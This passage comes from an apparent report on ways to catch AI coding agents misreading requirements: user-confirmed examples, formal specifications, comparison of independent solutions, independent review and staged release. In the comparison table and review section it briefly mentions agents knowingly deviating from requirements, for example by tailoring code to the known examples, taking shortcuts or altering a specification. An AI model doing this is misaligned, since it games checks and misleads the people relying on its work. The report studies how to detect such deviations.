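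A second version asked users to supply the expected result themselves. They were right 64 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than with no help. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For `[1,2,4,6]`, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed result accepted it, but half of those who had to fill in the result wrote 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program.

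People may therefore be better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. But they may accept a wrong answer that looks reasonable, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that some users might have approved 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. The researchers explained each task to the participants, so the study doesn't show how well examples work for people who haven't decided what they want.

#### Choosing examples that separate the readings

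An example is useful only if different readings of the requirements give different results for it. Approving the volume of a sphere with a radius of 3.5 doesn't settle what should happen with a negative radius. TiCoder can find a useful example only if its programs happen to disagree. Mitsui's method instead has a model identify a point the requirements leave open, write two programs that handle it differently, and run both on an example to confirm that their results differ. The user then chooses one of the results, and that choice becomes a permanent test.

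One model produced a usable example of the intended point for 34 of the 40 tasks, and another did so for 36. When Mitsui ran these examples on 703 separately written programs, the verdicts matched the benchmark's classification 96 to 97 percent of the time. However, the tasks were created mainly by a model, and Mitsui didn't measure how much work the choices would be for real users.

In both methods, the user sees only the cases that a model has produced. The examples for the tool that emails every customer will show the missing opt-out rule only if they include a customer who has opted out. Similarly, an agent that assumes CSV and TSV should behave alike may never offer a choice about CSV.

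### Turning the request into a formal specification

A formal specification can cover every input, whereas an example covers only one. Lahiri describes a range of options that starts with individual tests, followed by conditions that the program checks as it runs and then logical statements that a verifier can prove. The range ends with specialised languages from which tools generate the code automatically.

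If a user wants to remove every number that appears more than once, the specification needs two statements. Every number in the result must appear exactly once in the original list, and every number that appears exactly once in the original list must be in the result. Without the second statement, a program could always return an empty list and still satisfy the specification.

Lahiri reports a mistake of this kind in a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats, but it didn't require the result to include all the shared elements. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong". An automated check exposed the gap by replacing the correct outputs in test examples with wrong ones and seeing whether the specification rejected them.

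That check still depends on examples with the right answers. Lahiri's central point is that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct. A proof that the code matches the specification doesn't help if the user can't read the specification's logic, so somebody has to translate that logic back into examples or plain language.

#### Is it the formality that helps?

People often find errors when they formalize requirements, but the formal notation may not be the reason. In *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, Habli and Rae (2014) offer five explanations. The notation may force people to be precise, or rewriting the requirements in any new form may reveal the errors. The people who do this work may be more expert or spend more time on it. The benefit could also come from the automated tools that formal notations make possible.

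Habli and Rae proposed an experiment that would vary these five factors separately, but they didn't report any results. If the benefit comes from rewriting, a coding agent could get much of it by restating the request in plain English, which the user can also check. If it comes from precision or automated tools, the extra work of writing logic may be worthwhile.

Researchers could now run part of this experiment with language models by having one model rewrite the same requirements in English or in logic, with the same token limit for each. The results might not apply to people, but they would be useful for designing agents.

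#### Faults in specifications that agents write

*SpecFirst* (2026) shows how an agent's own specification can introduce errors. One agent studied an existing program and described its behaviour, and another rebuilt the program from that description. The researchers examined 50 failed tests. In 52 percent, the code was wrong even though the description was right. The description left out the relevant behaviour in 10 percent, was too imprecise in 26 percent and was wrong in 4 percent.

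In the two failures that make up the 4 percent, the code did exactly what the incorrect description specified. These are the purest cases of faithfully building the wrong thing, and they were rare compared with ordinary coding faults. But the agent had a working program to study, which usually isn't available when an agent builds something new.

Formal specifications are more promising for detecting conflicts. If sales and legal both state their demands in logic, a solver can show that no program satisfies both. Running saved examples can also reveal a conflict that isn't obvious from the wording. In one of Mitsui's cases, adding a rule made the model override an earlier decision. Both models missed the conflict in all five attempts when asked to compare the text of the two rules, but running the saved example exposed it immediately. Mitsui found too few such conflicts to show how often this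 would help.

### Comparing independent solutions

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares several programs written for the same request to decide when to involve the user. If they all give the same outputs, the system returns one of them. If the outputs differ, it asks the user about the difference and writes a new program based on the answer.

The system classified 140 of 427 short tasks as ambiguous. When people answered its questions, GPT-4's success rate rose from 71 to 81 percent. But the participants could see tests with the expected results, so they knew more about the right answer than an unsure user would.

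Suppose a request has two possible readings, and a fraction *q* of solutions takes the less common one. If a system generates *n* solutions independently, the chance that they disagree is

1 − *q*ⁿ − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the solutions take the less common reading or all take the more common one.

| Solutions that take the less common reading | 5 solutions | 10 solutions | 300 solutions |
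|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 95% |

The method works well when a model's solutions are split between two readings, but poorly when 99 percent of them share the same wrong reading. These figures assume that at least one input produces different outputs under the two readings. Otherwise, the solutions look identical no matter how many there are.

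When solutions disagree, the system should ask for clarification rather than pick the majority answer. If 70 percent of solutions misread the requirement, the majority in a random group of five will be wrong about 84 percent of the time.

#### When every solution shares the mistake

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested three 2025 models on deliberately unclear versions of short programming tasks. On one benchmark, five solutions from the same model behaved identically on 79 to 90 percent of the tasks. With ten solutions, the range fell to 50 to 73 percent.

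On 23 to 55 percent of these tasks, all ten solutions agreed and were wrong. One task was to find the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's expected answer was the largest whole number. Claude's interpretation was reasonable, so reading the request more carefully would probably not have prevented the failure.

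The researchers then simulated ClarifyGPT's procedure with GPT-4.1-mini and a model playing the user. Asking questions raised the success rate on ambiguous tasks from 36 to 51 percent, still below the 76 percent on the original versions. Across the five sets of unclear tasks, the system produced a wrong solution without asking any questions for 11 to 50 percent of tasks.

More solutions would catch more of these cases. Richter and Papadakis estimate that it takes about 300 to be 95 percent confident that any reading not yet seen has less than a 1 percent chance of appearing. Generating that many with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have cost about a dollar per short exercise, but it would be much harder to justify for a task that takes an agent several hours.

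*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that ambiguous requirements make outputs vary more, both within one model and between models. This is compatible with Richter and Papadakis, who also found that unclear requests increased disagreement on average. Disagreement is therefore a good warning sign that a request is unclear, but agreement is weak evidence that it is clear.

#### Do different programmers make different mistakes?

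Using different authors would help if they misunderstood different things. Knight and Leveson tested a similar idea with people in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing their work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

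The researchers ran the programs on a million random cases. Each program succeeded on more than 99 percent of them, and six never failed. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed. Based on the published failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but several programmers checked only one of these. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. Their experiment therefore shows that programmers working separately can make the same mistakes on difficult parts of a problem, even when the specification is adequate.

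*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, using five scaffolds and three programming languages. At least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. There were 158 pairs of programs from different scaffolds in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

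The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This looks more like a shared mistake in geometry than a misread requirement. Comparing the programs would miss either kind of mistake, though, if every program made it.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a few very unreliable programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group of three. But voting couldn't remove a fault that most of a group shared.

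Better models may share more of their remaining mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them.

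Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting, and multiple-choice questions differ from open-ended programming. But if the pattern also holds for coding agents, comparing their solutions will become less effective at finding misreadings as the agents improve.

### Review by someone who hasn't seen the agent's interpretation

A reviewer who starts with the agent's plan may adopt its misunderstanding. Zeng and colleagues suspected that their developer agent did this when it trusted a faulty design over the original requirements. A separate reviewer should therefore begin with the request, the need behind it and the old code, but not the agent's plan or summary.

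Before looking at the new code, the reviewer should write down what ought to change. For OpenRefine, this might be "TSV cells keep their spaces when trimming is off, and everything else stays the same." A quick test of CSV import with trimming on would expose the misreading. If the reviewer read the agent's explanation first, the CSV change might look deliberate.

Using a second model as a reviewer costs little, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent misreads 50 of 1,000 requests, and the reviewer catches every misreading it doesn't share. The reviewer would miss five if it shared 10 percent of the misreadings and 30 if it shared 60 percent.

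Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it shared with them. This effect was stronger for models from the same company. The grader also underrated models more accurate than itself. A weak reviewer may therefore reject a strong agent's correct work, so the best reviewer is probably a capable model from another company.

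A person who needs the software can catch omissions that no model could infer. For example, a customer service manager may know that some people have opted out of email, even if no document mentions it. But a fresh reader will miss many problems. In Jones's figures, independent verification and acceptance testing each find an average of 35 percent of defects.

To catch knowing deviations, the reviewer should also read the agent's record, but only after forming an independent view of the requirement.

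### Releasing the software to a few users first

In a staged release, developers give a new version to a small group and watch for problems before giving it to everyone. This can reveal requirements that nobody knew about before launch. According to Jones, testing by outside users finds 30 to 50 percent of defects, with an average of 40 percent.

Before releasing a change to an existing program, developers can also run the old and new versions on the same real files and compare the outputs. For OpenRefine, this would show that CSV cells had changed even though the request mentioned only TSV. The comparison can reveal a mistake nobody predicted, as long as the files include an affected case and somebody questions the difference.

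A small release can miss a rare problem. Suppose a misreading affects one user in 200, and one in ten of those users reports it. Each user has a 1 in 2,000 chance of sending a report. With 1,000 users, the chance of getting at least one report is 39 percent, and it takes about 6,000 users to reach 95 percent. Users are even less likely to report mistakes they can't see, such as a missing discount.

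Developers can therefore watch what users do as well as read what they report. If many users immediately undo an action or repeat the same step several times, the website may not be doing what they expect. These signs don't identify the cause, so somebody still has to ask the users what they were trying to do.

A user surprised by an agent's software may have found a misread requirement, a defective one, or correct behaviour that needs explaining. Lutz and Mikulski describe an example of the last. A tester expected a spacecraft component to reject commands while it was switched off, but the commands ran when the component restarted, as the requirements specified. The researchers still recommended documenting this, because the same misunderstanding could have serious effects during a mission.

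Staged release is a poor first check when a mistake can't be undone. A company can't recall an email sent to a customer who had opted out, and it may be unable to restore deleted accounts. A small first batch limits the harm, but checking the list of recipients or accounts beforehand is safer.

### Which method catches which failure?

The ratings below are rough judgements, because the studies tested these methods on different tasks. A team can combine methods according to how much harm a mistake would likely cause. For a small change to existing code, comparing the old and new behaviour and confirming one example may be enough. A system that moves money or deletes data justifies a requirements review and an independent reviewer as well.

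| Method | Ambiguity | Omission | Conflict | Misreading | Knowing deviation | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | Often | Sometimes, if a reviewer knows the missing fact | Often, if all sides take part | Only if people also review the agent's plan | No | High: several people read and discuss the text |
| Confirmed examples | Often, if the examples separate the readings | Rarely | Only if both sides see the examples | Often, if an example covers the mistake | Sometimes, if the agent can't tailor its code to them | Low: a few choices per task |
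| Formal specification | Often | Sometimes | Often, if it includes both demands | Often, if people check its meaning | Often, if the agent can't change it and the proof covers the requirement | High: somebody must check what the logic means |
| Comparison of independent solutions | Sometimes | Only if solutions fill the gap differently | Sometimes | Only if some solutions read the request correctly | Sometimes, if the others don't take the same shortcut | Low: a person answers questions about differences |
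| Separate review | Often | Sometimes, especially with a person who knows the need | Sometimes | Often, unless the reviewer shares the mistake | Often, if the reviewer also reads the code and record | Low with a model, medium with a person |
| Staged release and monitoring | Sometimes | Often, if users can see the effect | Sometimes, when one side complains | Often, if users can see the effect | Sometimes | Medium: people investigate reports and differences |
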